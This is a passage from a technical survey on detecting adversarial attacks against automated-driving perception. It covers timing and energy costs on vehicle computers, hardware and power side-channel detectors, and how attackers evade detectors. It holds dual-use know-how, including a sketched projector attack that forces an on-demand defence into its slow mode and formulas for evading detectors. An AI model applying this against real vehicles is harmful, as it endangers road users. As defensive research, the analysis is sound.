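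ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends this approach to AI. Its chapter on measures during operation includes technical safety measures, collecting data from the field and retraining. ISO considers detailed requirements impossible for such varied systems, so developers must build a safety argument for each project. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises the document for assuming that developers already have target error rates derived from other standards. It says this assumption is wrong for cars that drive themselves under limited conditions.

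The guidance also covers AI used as a safety mechanism. A developer who adds a neural network to detect attacks therefore has to argue that this network is safe too, including when it raises a false alarm.

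## Time, memory and energy on vehicle computers

Most of the running times given so far come from desktop graphics cards, laptops or servers. A car's computer is usually slower, and it has to run the adversarial-example detector alongside the object detector, tracker and planner.

### The budget

*AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a 100-millisecond deadline for perception, taken from a 2018 study of driving computers by S.-C. Lin and co-authors. A car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres in that time. According to *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks that slow neural networks down, no single deadline suits every car, because the acceptable delay depends on speed, sensor rate, braking distance and the control system. The studies it reviews use limits between 30 and 500 milliseconds.

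The frame rate sets a second limit. At 30 frames a second, a system that takes 100 milliseconds per image must skip two of every three frames or process several at once.

The measurements below come from NVIDIA's Jetson boards, which developers use for robots and experimental vehicles. The AGX Xavier, from 2018, draws up to about 30 watts, and the AGX Orin, from 2022, up to about 60. *PatchBlock* lists 12 processor cores and up to 2,048 graphics cores for the Orin, and half as many for the smaller Orin Nano. On all three boards, the central processor (CPU) and the graphics processor (GPU) share one memory, so a detector's stored data take up space that camera images and other networks also need. NVIDIA has since released a faster generation, Thor, so detectors would probably run faster in a car designed in late 2026 than the times below suggest.

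### A cost model

If every step runs in sequence, the time for one image is

T = (1 + n) · t + t_pre + t_det + t_post,

where t is the bare inference time and n the number of extra forward passes through the protected model. The other terms are the time to prepare the image, for example by filtering it, the time for the detector's own network, and the time to compare outputs and compute the score. Dividing by t gives the cost as a multiple of bare inference.

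The next table applies this model to detectors from the earlier sections. The totals are estimates from counts of arithmetic and forward passes.

| Detector | Extra passes | Other work | Total, in multiples of bare inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PercepGuard | 0 | A tiny recurrent network per tracked object | Close to 1 |
| Mahalanobis distance or layer regression | 0 | Under 1% more arithmetic | About 1.01 |
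| Branch on a hidden layer | 0 | About 1.6% more arithmetic | About 1.02 |
| VisionGuard | 1 | JPEG compression or brightening | 2, plus the alteration |
| MagNet, comparing outputs | 1 | One autoencoder run | 2, plus the autoencoder |
| Second perception network | 0 | A whole network of similar size | About 2 |
| Mahalanobis distance with input nudge | 1 | A backward pass | About 3 |
| Feature squeezing | 3 | Three filters | 4, plus the filters |
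| Log-odds test with N noisy copies | N | Random noise | N + 1 |
| USAD | 200 | A test on each batch | Over 200 |

Detectors that reuse the protected model's activations or tracks need the least computing resources, while those that rerun the model many times need more than a car's computer can provide.

The ranking can change when a step that involves little arithmetic runs slowly on the CPU. Wu and colleagues tested JPEG compression as a defence on the AGX Xavier. Compressing an image and then running the object detector took 6.7 times as long as running the object detector alone, mostly because of the encoding. VisionGuard also needs a second forward pass, so with the same encoder it would take about 7.7 times as long as the object detector alone, or 109 milliseconds. That exceeds the whole deadline, although VisionGuard appears to need little computation in the table.

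### AdROD's random ensemble

AdROD protects YOLO-small, a compact object detector, against patches that hide real objects. Its defence is an ensemble, a set of modified copies of the object detector, because a patch that fools one copy may not fool the others. AdROD generates new copies for every frame, so an attacker cannot know in advance which ones the car will use. It makes each copy as follows:

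1. It draws a vector z of random numbers.
2. Small generator networks turn z into two thin matrices, A and B, for each layer that AdROD modifies. The layer's weights Θ become Θ′ = Θ + BA.
3. The same z determines an order for shuffling the pixels within each 4 × 4 block of the image. Training teaches the copies to recognise objects in images shuffled this way.
4. The copy searches the shuffled image for objects.

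The thin matrices A and B save memory. A layer with 512 × 512 weights has 262,144 values, but A and B together have only 4,096 at rank 4, which Wu and colleagues chose. This reduces the generators from 635 million parameters to about 10 million, or from 2.5 gigabytes to 40 megabytes at four bytes per parameter. Training uses only clean images.

The defence needs both random weights and shuffling. One stop-sign patch attack succeeded in 73% of images with no defence, 61% with random weights alone, 50% with shuffling alone and 19.5% with both.

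AdROD has an always-on mode and an on-demand mode. The always-on mode runs ten copies on every frame. It keeps all boxes with a confidence of at least 0.5, plus the less confident boxes on which the copies disagree most. Disagreement helps reveal suppressed objects because a patch rarely suppresses an object equally in every copy, whereas ordinary false detections tend to be similar across copies.

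### The on-demand trigger

The on-demand mode normally runs only the unmodified object detector and a tracker. It starts the ensemble when a tracked object vanishes abruptly:

1. A Kalman filter predicts the position and size of every tracked object.
2. If an object disappears without first shrinking, as a receding or gradually hidden object would, AdROD puts it on a watch list and keeps predicting where it should be.
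3. If the object detector finds the object again almost at once, AdROD treats the gap as an ordinary miss.
4. After three misses in a row, AdROD generates copies one at a time and stops as soon as they have found every watched object.
5. If the copies keep failing, AdROD issues a warning and switches the ensemble off.

At 20 camera frames a second, three frames last 150 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 2.1 metres. In an outdoor test, the attack's success rate was 5.8% when the system reacted after three missed frames and 7.9% when it waited for five. Reacting after one missed frame lowered the rate to 3.3%, but ordinary misses then triggered the ensemble almost constantly.

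### AdROD's cost on the AGX Xavier

Wu and colleagues report the time each defence takes as a multiple of the inference time without a defence. The times in milliseconds below assume that this undefended inference takes 14.1 milliseconds, a figure calculated from their frame rates for AdROD's two modes. LGS and SAC are the gradient-smoothing and patch-segmentation defences described earlier, and ObjectSeeker masks many parts of the image in turn.

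| Defence | Multiple of bare inference | Time per frame | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 14 ms | 0.2 m |
| AdROD on demand, idle | 1.03 | 15 ms | 0.2 m |
| LGS | 1.1 | 16 ms | 0.2 m |
| AdROD on demand, average under attack | 5.08 | 72 ms | 1.0 m |
| SAC | 5.6 | 79 ms | 1.1 m |
| JPEG compression | 6.7 | 94 ms | 1.3 m |
| AdROD always on | 13.11 | 185 ms | 2.6 m |
| ObjectSeeker | 96.6 | 1,360 ms | 19 m |

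The always-on mode manages 5.4 frames a second. The on-demand mode manages 68.7 when idle and 13.9 on average under attack.

Wu and colleagues report that the unprotected object detector runs at 66.9 frames a second, which is slower than the idle on-demand mode even though that mode does extra work. The bare inference time of 14.1 milliseconds corresponds to about 71 frames a second, so the 66.9 figure probably comes from a separate run. Variation of this size between runs is larger than the 3% idle overhead, so that overhead is small but not precisely known.

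In the on-demand mode, each copy adds 1.21 times the bare inference time: 0.17 to generate its weights, 0.04 to shuffle the image and 1.00 to run the copy. The average of 5.08 therefore corresponds to about 3.3 copies per frame. Five copies take about 100 milliseconds, and all ten take about 185. Any frame that needs six or more copies misses the 100-millisecond deadline, so Wu and colleagues' conclusion that the on-demand mode meets it is true only of the average.

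### Does the slower perception still stop the car?

In the outdoor test, a car-mounted camera approached a stop sign with a printed patch from 20 metres away. Without a defence, the attack succeeded in every frame between 8 and 4 metres. The average success rate was 2.5% with AdROD's always-on mode and 5.8% with its on-demand mode. AdROD was less effective on footage from a separate vehicle security challenge, recorded at 20 km/h with a wider lens that made the sign appear smaller. Two versions of the patch succeeded in 72% and 76% of frames without a defence, in 22% and 31% with the always-on mode, and in about 34% with the on-demand mode.

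Wu and colleagues also simulated a car that had to stop at a patched sign. With 20 perception updates a second, neither mode missed a stop at speeds up to 35 km/h. At 40 km/h the on-demand mode sometimes missed one, because the sign was in view for too few frames to establish a track.

The AGX Xavier cannot run the always-on mode at 20 updates a second, so a further test with fewer updates is more realistic. In that test, the always-on mode still missed no stops at 40 km/h, the highest speed simulated, but the on-demand mode missed more stops at 5 to 10 updates a second. Wu and colleagues reduced how often results arrived but do not mention also delaying each result. At 40 km/h, the car would travel another 2.1 metres during the always-on mode's 185-millisecond delay.

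In another test, the attacker knew everything except the random numbers drawn at runtime. This raised the success rate of the stop-sign patch from 19.5% to at most 25.7%. The small increase is weaker evidence of AdROD's robustness than it appears, because patches optimised against ten generated copies succeeded in only about 23% of images even on the undefended object detector, compared with about 62% for patches optimised against two. The optimisation had apparently failed to produce a strong patch, so a better optimiser might succeed more often against AdROD.

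### PatchBlock on Jetson Orin boards

AdROD uses the GPU for its extra work. PatchBlock runs on the CPU instead and leaves the GPU to the protected model. It cleans each image before the protected model receives it:

1. It divides the image into windows about 50 pixels wide.
2. It measures the mutual information between each window and its neighbours, that is, how much the pixel values in one reveal about those in the other. Patches produce unusually high values.
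3. An isolation forest, a set of decision trees that repeatedly split the data, picks out windows that a few splits can separate from the rest.
4. PatchBlock rebuilds these windows from their main components only, which weakens the patch.

PatchBlock compares each window with its neighbours instead of with the whole image, which cut its second step from about 250 to 60 milliseconds on a laptop. It also chooses informative splits for its trees instead of random ones, so it needs fewer trees.

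An adversarial patch cut ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 79.6% to 3.0%. On the Orin, PatchBlock restored it to 68.0%, but the running times are much less encouraging.

| Board | Protected model | PatchBlock | Model alone | Distance at 50 km/h during PatchBlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orin | ResNet-50, 224 × 224 image | 204 ms | 61 ms | 2.8 m |
| Orin Nano | ResNet-50, 224 × 224 image | 318 ms | 72 ms | 4.4 m |
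| Orin | YOLOv4, 416 × 416 image | 782 ms | not reported | 10.9 m |
| Orin Nano | YOLOv4, 416 × 416 image | 1,384 ms | not reported | 19.2 m |

*PatchBlock* describes these times as feasible for real-time use because the CPU can prepare a batch of two to four images while the GPU works on earlier ones. This overlap increases the number of images processed per second but does not shorten the wait for any one image. Every time in the table exceeds 100 milliseconds, and the protected model starts only after that. A car's CPU also has other work, such as tracking.

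The results also show that a multiple of bare inference time measured on one computer may not hold on another. With VGG-19, PatchBlock took 5.5 times as long as the model on a laptop, 3.8 times on the Orin and 2.8 times on the Orin Nano. AdROD's multiples for CPU-bound methods such as JPEG compression could change just as much on another board.

*PatchBlock* is unusual in reporting energy use. On a laptop, a batch took 15.8 joules with PatchBlock, 20.6 with ODDR (another outlier-based defence) and 48.9 with Jedi. If each batch held four images, PatchBlock used about 4 joules per image, which would be 119 watts at 30 images a second. An Orin would probably need less energy per image than a laptop, but its entire power budget is about half of those 119 watts.

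### TRAIT and the price of parallel models

A low overhead can also depend on what a study leaves out of the calculation. *From Pixels to Trajectory* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports that its detector, TRAIT, adds about 28.5% to inference time. TRAIT saves a copy of the protected model after every epoch, or full pass through the training data. At runtime it sends each image through all the saved copies and measures how much each copy's output differs from the final model's. On clean images, this difference changes over the epochs in a characteristic way. A small network compresses the sequence of differences, a Fourier transform converts it to frequencies, and a detector trained only on clean images checks whether the result is normal.

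The detector works well against static attacks. It caught 97.5% of PGD examples at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, in a test on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet18 trained for 104 epochs and a target false positive rate of 1%.

The timing test used VGG16, also on CIFAR-10. One forward pass took 0.47 milliseconds, comparing the outputs took 0.004, compressing the sequence 0.06 and the final check 0.07. Gao and colleagues divide the last three times by the first, assuming that all the saved copies run in parallel with the protected model without adding time. They trained this VGG16 for 105 epochs, and running all 105 saved copies one after another would take about 49.5 milliseconds.

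A vehicle computer could not avoid most of this extra time by running the copies in parallel, because they would compete for the same GPU. Nor would this save much energy, since each copy still requires the same arithmetic. Memory is also an obstacle, since a ResNet18 takes about 45 megabytes at four bytes per weight, and 103 extra copies would need about 4.6 gigabytes.

With just the first ten saved copies, TRAIT still caught 95.1% of the PGD examples, and storage fell to about 0.45 gigabytes. That version needs 11 forward passes per image. If it were adapted to YOLO-small on the AGX Xavier, the passes alone would take about 155 milliseconds. Gao and colleagues suggest compressing the saved copies, which would reduce storage and computation, but they do not measure how this affects speed or detection.

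They also tested an attacker with access to all the saved copies. When the attack forced an image's sequence to stay close to the original's, it succeeded 3.3% of the time, and TRAIT caught 95.2% of those successes with a false positive rate of 2.4%. But the attack was a version of FGSM, and a stronger method might more often fool the model while keeping the sequences close.

### Why the worst case matters

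A braking system needs its result on time in the frame that shows a pedestrian, so a good average latency is not enough. An attacker can also target that frame with a latency attack, which is meant to make the system too slow but not necessarily wrong.

Gu and colleagues give a simple formula in their survey for when this causes a missed deadline. Suppose that a pipeline normally takes time T, that one stage accounts for a share f of it, and that the attack makes this stage A times slower. The pipeline misses a deadline D if

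A > 1 + (D/T − 1) / f.

Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) measured such an attack on the AGX Orin in *TrackFlood*. The attack alters the image so that the object detector reports many phantom objects. The object detectors they chose take the same time however many objects they report, but the tracker takes longer because it has to compare every new box with every existing track. The phantom tracks persist for many frames, so the work accumulates.

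With the object detector YOLOv10 and the tracker ByteTrack, the pipeline normally took about 5.6 milliseconds, including 2.3 for the tracker. The tracker would have to become about 13 times slower for the pipeline to miss a deadline of 33 milliseconds. Adding an attack detector that takes 20 milliseconds would reduce this to about four times. An attack detector can therefore make a latency attack easier by using up spare time, even if the pipeline still normally meets its deadline.

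At the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, this pipeline ran 1.47 times slower under attack and missed no deadlines. At 32/255, it ran 6.9 times slower and missed 62% of its deadlines. With OC-SORT, another tracker, it ran 13.5 times slower and missed every deadline. The attacker needs full knowledge of the object detector and control over the pixels, so these results are weak evidence of what someone at the roadside could do.

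The survey covers more severe attacks. SlowTrack, which also altered pixels digitally, raised tracking time on an AGX Orin from 3.3 to 140 milliseconds. SlowPerception used a projector to create phantom objects and caused average delays of 2.5 seconds, with collisions in 97% of simulated runs.

Other attacks target non-maximum suppression, the step in which many object detectors remove duplicate boxes, but their practical effect is doubtful. According to Gu and colleagues, Monteuuis and colleagues retested four of these attacks on 15 versions of YOLO and found that the attacks did not transfer between versions or model sizes. They also calculated that an attack could not make this step exceed a time budget of 100 to 500 milliseconds on a GPU, because the object detector limits the number of candidate boxes. On a CPU, the delay with YOLOv5 could reach two seconds.

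Limiting the amount of work protects a stage only if the limit applies before that stage's expensive step. Capping the number of boxes that leave duplicate removal reduces the tracker's load but does not make duplicate removal faster. In the TrackFlood experiments, passing at most ten boxes per frame to the tracker cut the slowdown with the object detector RT-DETR from 8% to 1%. The cap also discarded 58% of the boxes in clean frames, some of which could have been pedestrians.

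### Forcing an on-demand defence into its costly mode

AdROD's on-demand mode is attractive because it adds 3% to resource use when idle, but it can use almost 13 times as much when all ten copies run. Gu and colleagues identify this kind of gap between average and maximum resource use as something attackers can exploit.

An attacker could probably exploit AdROD without hiding any object. Suppose a projector shows a fake stop sign for long enough to establish a track and then switches off. The sign vanishes without shrinking, so AdROD starts the ensemble after three frames and runs all ten copies without finding the sign. Each frame takes about 185 milliseconds until AdROD stops searching, and the attacker can then repeat the projection. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that short-lived false detections can activate the ensemble, but they limit their threat model to attacks on real objects and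 do not test deliberate activation.

The closest direct evidence comes from *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, 2021), which describes attacks on a different kind of defence. These defences check whether small changes to an input could have altered a prediction, and hand over to a fallback when they cannot rule this out. Poisoning 1% of the training data reduced the share of predictions that passed the check by up to 95 percentage points, which shifted most of the load to the fallback. That attacker needs access to the training data, whereas the projector attack on AdROD would need only a view of the road ahead of the car.

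The slowdown could also help a second attack, in which a phantom sign keeps the system slow while a patch hides a real sign. With all ten copies running, AdROD processes about 5.4 frames a second, which is within the range where the on-demand mode missed more stops at 40 km/h.

AdROD's rule for giving up limits how long this lasts by switching off the ensemble, possibly just before the car reaches the patched sign. Capping the number of copies per frame would be safer. With at most four copies, a frame would take about 83 milliseconds, within the deadline even under attack, but AdROD would fail to recover some objects that only the fifth or a later copy would have found. Running all ten copies within 100 milliseconds would require a computer almost twice as fast as the AGX Xavier, and most of that capacity would go unused in normal driving.

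## Detection built into the chip or read from its power use

The detectors timed on the Jetson boards ran on hardware designed for ordinary inference. A chip designer can reduce the overhead of detection by adding circuits that collect the data the detector needs while the model runs. Another approach measures physical side effects of the computation, such as power use, without changing the chip. Most of the evidence for both approaches comes from tests of small pixel changes on image classifiers, and many of those classifiers are tiny.

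### Ptolemy's activation paths

Gan, Qiu and colleagues (2020), in *Ptolemy*, found that images of the same class tend to activate similar sets of neurons. If an attack makes a stop sign look like a speed-limit sign to the network, the neurons behind that answer may not be the ones that real speed-limit signs activate. Their detector, Ptolemy, checks this as follows:

1. It starts at the output neuron of the predicted class, whose value is a sum of contributions from neurons in the layer before.
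2. It ranks these contributions and keeps the smallest set that makes up at least a share θ of the total. The neurons in this set are the important ones.
3. It repeats this for every important neuron, layer by layer, back to the input. The result is the image's activation path P(x), stored as one bit per neuron.
4. It compares this path with the class path P_c, which contains every neuron that was important for at least one correctly classified training image of the predicted class.

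Suppose contributions of 0.24, 0.10, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.03 add up to a neuron's value of 0.50. With θ = 0.5, the important neurons must together contribute at least 0.25, so Ptolemy keeps the first two.

The similarity is the share of the image's important neurons that also lie on the class path:

S = |P(x) ∩ P_c| / |P(x)|.

A random forest of 100 decision trees uses the similarity to label the image as clean or adversarial. The comparison works only if different classes have different paths. In AlexNet, an eight-layer classifier, the paths of two ImageNet classes were 36% alike on average. In ResNet18, the figure was 61% on CIFAR-10, which has fewer and more similar classes.

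In software, finding the path took far longer than inference because sorting contributions is hard to do in parallel. The total overhead was 15.4 times on AlexNet and 50.7 times on ResNet50. The basic method also has to store every contribution until the network finishes, which multiplies memory use.

### How the compiler and hardware hide the work

Gan and colleagues reduce this overhead with a forward version of the method, which picks the largest neurons in each layer as soon as that layer finishes instead of waiting for the final answer. The compiler can then reorder the instructions so that the chip analyses one layer while computing the next. They also avoid sorting the contributions by using a fixed threshold. A small circuit beside each multiplier can compare each contribution with the threshold and store the result as a single bit.

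For versions that still need sorting, the compiler has the chip recompute the few contributions it needs instead of storing them all, because fewer than 5% of the stored values were used. The added circuits, mostly memory, increase the accelerator's area by 5.2%.

The table gives total time and energy as multiples of bare inference.

| Version | AlexNet, time | AlexNet, energy | ResNet18, time |
|---|---|---|---|
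| Backward, with sorting | 12.3 | 7.7 | 195.4 |
| Backward, sorting only in the second half of the network | 1.7 | 1.4 | 47.3 |
| Backward, fixed thresholds | 1.2 | 1.1 | 3.2 |
| Forward, fixed thresholds | 1.02 | 1.16 | 2.1 |

Ptolemy's best-known figure, an overhead of about 2%, applies only to the forward version on AlexNet. On ResNet18, the same version more than doubled inference time, because deeper networks have more important neurons and the chip can no longer do all the analysis without adding time. Object detectors in cars are usually deeper than AlexNet, so the ResNet18 figure is a better guide to their overhead.

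The backward version with sorting had an average AUC of 0.94 on AlexNet against five static attacks, and the forward version's was 0.03 to 0.05 lower. Sorting contributions in only the last three layers was a better compromise. It took 1.1 times as much time and energy as inference without detection, with almost the same AUC as analysing all eight layers.

Gan and colleagues designed this chip's circuit but did not have it manufactured. They estimated its size and power with standard tools and simulated its timing cycle by cycle.

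### HASI and DNNGuard

Samavatian, Majumdar and colleagues (2021) built a working prototype of their detector, *HASI*, on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the developer can reconfigure. HASI compares a normal forward pass with a noisy one, much like the software detectors that add noise to the image or use dropout. It creates the noise by ignoring some of the network's weights, and it ignores more of them when the network is more confident. The extra noise helps detect attacks that produce confident mistakes, which a small amount of noise would not disturb.

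HASI accepts the image if the L1 distance between the two outputs is very small and flags it if the distance is very large. Otherwise it makes another noisy pass and averages the distances.

Ignoring weights speeds up an ordinary GPU only slightly because the ignored weights are irregularly placed. HASI's scheduler therefore groups filters with similar numbers of remaining weights, so that parallel circuits finish at about the same time. The prototype took 1.58 times as long as bare inference on ResNet50 and about twice as long on VGG16. In their summary, Samavatian and colleagues report that running the method on a GPU takes 14 to 20 times as long as bare inference, but in their results they report 6 to 20 times. These figures are averages, and an attacker who kept images in the uncertain range could probably force additional passes.

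On ImageNet, HASI detected 86% of adversarial examples against VGG16 and 88% against ResNet50, with a false positive rate of 6%. Feature squeezing detected 55% and 79%, with false positive rates of 6% and 3%. HASI's advantage was largest against high-confidence attacks. For one such attack on VGG16, it detected 78% to 93% of examples, while feature squeezing detected 4%. Feature squeezing did better against attacks that changed only a few pixels.

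Samavatian and colleagues also tested attacks designed to keep the L1 distance small. The strongest attack reduced HASI's detection rate on ResNet50 to 39%, but it changed the image about five times as much as the next strongest attack, which HASI detected 84% of the time.

DNNGuard divides an accelerator between the protected model and a detection network so that both can run at once. This can produce the detector's result sooner, but it does not reduce the total arithmetic. If the detection network needs half as many multiplications as the protected model, the chip must do 1.5 times as many as it would for the model alone, so the designer must accept slower inference or add multipliers. Samavatian and colleagues, who proposed a rival design, describe DNNGuard's overhead as high.

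### Stopping early and measuring current

A detector can also save energy by stopping inference when it finds an attack. In *Noise Sensitivity-Based Energy Efficient and Robust Adversary Detection in Neural Networks*, Sterneck, Moitra and Panda (2021) attach a small network to the hidden layer whose activations change most under attack. If this detector flags an image, the accelerator skips the remaining layers. They estimate that the network with the detector uses less energy than the original. Part of this saving comes from using 8-bit or 12-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which would also save energy without a detector. The rest depends on the share of images that are adversarial, which would be close to zero on the road.

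Moitra and Panda (2021), in *DetectX*, designed a detector for analogue chips that multiply by passing current through a grid of adjustable resistors. Each input voltage drives a current through a resistor that represents a weight, and the currents in each column add up. DetectX adds the magnitudes of the column currents I₁, …, I_m in the first layer:

SoI = Σⱼ |Iⱼ|.

Adversarial images produced slightly higher totals than clean ones, but in an ordinary network the difference was too small to use. Moitra and Panda therefore retrain the first layer to widen the difference, then freeze it and train the rest of the network on clean and attacked images. Because DetectX requires this retraining, it can't be used with a perception model bought as a sealed product.

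At runtime, a table converts the total into the probability that the image is clean. The circuit then draws a random number between 0 and 1 and accepts the image if the number is below that probability. An image with a 95% probability of being clean is therefore rejected one time in 20, which would cause frequent false alarms on a camera stream.

DetectX's circuits use about 2.7 nanojoules per CIFAR-10 image, and Moitra and Panda report an AUC above 0.95 against strong attacks. Both figures come from simulation and circuit models. The detection tests assumed perfect resistors, and detection became less accurate when Moitra and Panda simulated realistic variation between resistors. Changes in lighting could also cause errors, because the first layer is linear and doubling all the input voltages would double the total current without any attack.

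### AdvScan's power measurements

*AdvScan* describes a detector of the same name that looks for signs of an attack in a chip's power use. Its developers, Paul and Zuzak of the Rochester Institute of Technology, placed a 10-ohm resistor in the supply line of a microcontroller, a small low-power computer on one chip. The voltage across the resistor shows how much current the chip is drawing. That current depends on the data the chip is processing, so an attack that changes the network's activations should also change the measured power use.

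They tested two microcontrollers, based on the Arm Cortex-M4 and Cortex-M33 processors, with small networks for handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 images and spoken commands. Before deployment, they prepared a reference for each class:

1. Record power traces for about 100 clean inputs of the class. To save memory, record only the network's final layer, which was the most sensitive to attacks.
2. Filter every trace to keep a narrow band around 26.25 MHz, the chip's operating frequency.
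3. Choose one filtered trace at random as the template.
4. Compute the correlation of every other trace with the template. The results show how much clean traces normally vary.

At runtime, AdvScan records one trace, filters it and computes its correlation with the template of the predicted class. A one-sample t-test then gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the input were clean. AdvScan flags the input if the p-value is below 0.00001.

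The template is a single trace rather than an average. Paul and Zuzak averaged 150 traces in a preliminary experiment because individual unfiltered traces of clean and attacked images looked almost identical. With filtering, one trace was enough for each decision, which matters because an attacker may submit an image only once.

AdvScan made 40 errors across 318,400 clean and adversarial inputs, and every error was an attack it failed to detect. Of these, 24 were on spoken commands, 10 on CIFAR-10 and 6 on digits.

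The description of the t-test does not fit these results. The usual formula is

t = (x̄ − μ₀) / (s / √n),

where x̄ is the mean of n clean correlations, s their standard deviation and μ₀ the value being tested. With n = 100, a correlation only 0.47 standard deviations from the mean would already trigger an alarm, and about 64% of clean inputs would be at least that far away. Since AdvScan raised no false alarms, the program probably compared each new correlation with the spread of individual values, without dividing by √n.

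In that case, the threshold should produce about one false alarm per 100,000 clean inputs, or roughly one an hour at 30 frames a second. This assumes that the correlations for clean inputs follow a bell curve even in the far tails. The developers checked the curve's shape with only 100 values per class, far too few to confirm an error rate of one in 100,000.

### Latency on the microcontroller

AdvScan takes about 2.6 milliseconds per decision when it runs on the same microcontroller as the network. Inference alone takes 0.96 milliseconds, and processing the trace takes 1.65. If a second microcontroller does the analysis, the total is about 13 milliseconds over the fastest of three standard connections and 871 over the slowest, mostly because of the time needed to send the trace. A car at 50 km/h travels 12 metres in 871 milliseconds.

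The system can withhold the network's answer until AdvScan has checked it, or use the answer immediately and raise an alarm later. The second option adds no delay to inference, but the car might act on a wrong label before the alarm is raised.

The inference time of 0.96 milliseconds is too short for ResNet-20, the network used for CIFAR-10. At 26.25 MHz, it allows about 25,000 clock cycles, but ResNet-20 needs about 41 million multiplications per image. The figure must therefore refer to a much smaller network or to part of one. Recording a 26.25 MHz signal directly also takes more than 52 million samples a second. The microcontrollers' own sensors take only about 5 million, while the external sensor takes 105 million, which is fast enough. The 2.6-millisecond latency and the detection rates may therefore come from different set-ups.

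### Attacks that shape the power trace

Paul and Zuzak also tested an attacker who knew AdvScan's threshold. The attacker started with a strong perturbation and weakened it until AdvScan stopped raising an alarm. In 500 trials for each attack, no image both escaped detection and fooled the network.

This attacker did not try to shape the power trace. A stronger attack might not need a model of the chip's power use, because AdvScan records power use only during the final layer, whose computation depends on its fixed weights and the activations it receives. If an attacker altered a stop sign until those activations matched the ones from a real speed-limit sign, the power traces should match too, apart from noise.

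Gan and colleagues used this kind of attack against Ptolemy, making the input's activations match those of a clean image from another class. The attack changed the label every time, and detection became less accurate as the attack matched more layers. AdvScan checks only one layer, so it could be easier to evade.

The evidence that attacked inputs have unusual activations is also weaker than it appears. In one experiment, Paul and Zuzak altered images of the digit 0 until the network labelled them 6, then compared the resulting final-layer activations with those of clean zeros. A large difference is unsurprising, because a clean 6 would also produce different activations from a clean 0. The power comparison was fairer because it used the template for 6.

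### Electromagnetic emissions and performance counters

*EMShepherd* (Ding, Gongye and colleagues, 2023) detects adversarial examples from an FPGA accelerator's electromagnetic emissions, recorded with a nearby probe and an oscilloscope. The detector divides the recording into segments and converts each into a plot of how its frequencies change over time. A separate network for each segment estimates the class of the input image from the emissions alone. An autoencoder trained on clean examples of the predicted class then checks whether the networks' combined outputs look normal.

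EMShepherd detected over 90% of adversarial examples from every attack tested on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, with a false positive rate below 10%. Like AdvScan, it needs one recording per decision and no adversarial examples for training, but its analysis takes much more computation. To protect LeNet-5, a five-layer classifier, Ding and colleagues used 18 segments of the recording, each with its own VGG-11-type network, which is much larger than LeNet-5. Paul and Zuzak put the latency at 169 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 2.3 metres. Ding and colleagues argue that an attacker would find it extremely hard to shape the emissions because they depend on the data in complicated ways. The activation-matching attack avoids that difficulty, although it would have to match activations in several layers.

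*AdvHunter* (2024) describes a detector that reads hardware performance counters, which count processor events such as failed attempts to find data in fast memory. It therefore needs no probe or resistor. The detector identifies unusual activity using Gaussian mixture models, which combine several bell curves. Paul and Zuzak list its accuracy as 98.74%, but give no latency.

### From a microcontroller to a vehicle's processor

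A microcontroller running one small network is close to ideal for these measurements. The main processor in a car runs object detection, tracking and planning at the same time, so a sensor on its power supply records their combined power use. AdvScan's filter removes noise at other frequencies, but tasks that share a clock would produce signals in the same band. Reducing random noise to a tenth by averaging would take 100 traces, and each camera frame provides one.

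Performance counters can separate the activity of different programs to some extent, but programs that share fast memory displace each other's data, so the planner's work could change the object detector's counts. *Detect Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks With GPU Monitoring* proposes reading performance indicators from the graphics processor instead, which is closer to the hardware used in vehicles. A 2026 overview, *Evolving Landscape of Attacks on AI Hardware and Robust Defenses*, recommends counters designed for AI accelerators. These could exclude work on the CPU, but not work by other networks on the same accelerator.

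AdvScan also needs new calibration templates whenever the hardware or the network changes, and may need them as the chip ages. Paul and Zuzak did not test whether two chips of the same type can share templates. If they cannot, a manufacturer would have to calibrate every car separately and repeat the work after each software update.

AdvScan and EMShepherd also need a single predicted class per image, because they compare each measurement with clean examples of that class. An object detector may report three cars, a cyclist and a traffic light in one frame, and no manufacturer could record clean examples for every such combination. A traffic-sign classifier that examines one cropped sign at a time would suit these methods better, especially on a separate chip with its own power supply.

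## How attackers evade detectors

A detector that computes its anomaly score with differentiable operations gives the attacker a second gradient to follow. The first gradient shows how to change each pixel to push the protected model towards a wrong label. The second shows how to change each pixel to lower the anomaly score. Evading the detector therefore adds one condition to a search that the attacker was running anyway:

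find x′ such that C(x′) = t, g(x′) < τ and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

An attacker who must also hold the detector's anomaly score constant can usually still change the image in many ways. For small changes, this condition rules out only one direction, the one in which the score changes fastest. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so 3,071 independent directions remain. A detector can resist this kind of attack only if nearly every small change that fools the model also raises the score.

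Most adaptive attacks combine the two aims in a joint loss:

minimise L(x′) + λ · g(x′), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

L is the protected model's loss for the attacker's target class, and the weight λ sets how much the attacker prioritizes evading the detector. The attacks on Metzen's branch, SpaNN and PercepGuard all used variants of this formula.

### Merging the classifier and the detector

In their 2017 review, Carlini and Wagner attacked ten detectors from seven papers. For detectors that are themselves neural networks, they avoided a separate detector term by merging the two networks into one classifier G with an extra class, "adversarial". If Zᵢ(x) is the protected classifier's raw score for class i, and D(x) is the detector's raw score, which is positive when it flags the image, then

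Gᵢ(x) = Zᵢ(x) for the N ordinary classes, and

G_N+1(x) = (D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Zⱼ(x).

Suppose the classifier's scores are 2, 5 and 1. If D = 0.4, the extra class scores 1.4 × 5 = 7, which is the highest score, so G outputs "adversarial". If D = −0.2, the extra class scores 4, and G outputs the second class, just as the classifier would. This works as long as the highest ordinary score is positive. The attacker can then run the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack on G. Any image that G assigns to the target class fools the classifier and passes the detector.

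The multiplication keeps the extra score on the same scale as the other scores. If the loss varied by several orders of magnitude during the search, no single value of the attack's balancing constant c would work at both the beginning and the end.

The table shows results for five of the ten detectors. The last column gives the average L2 change that the attack needed without the detector and with it.

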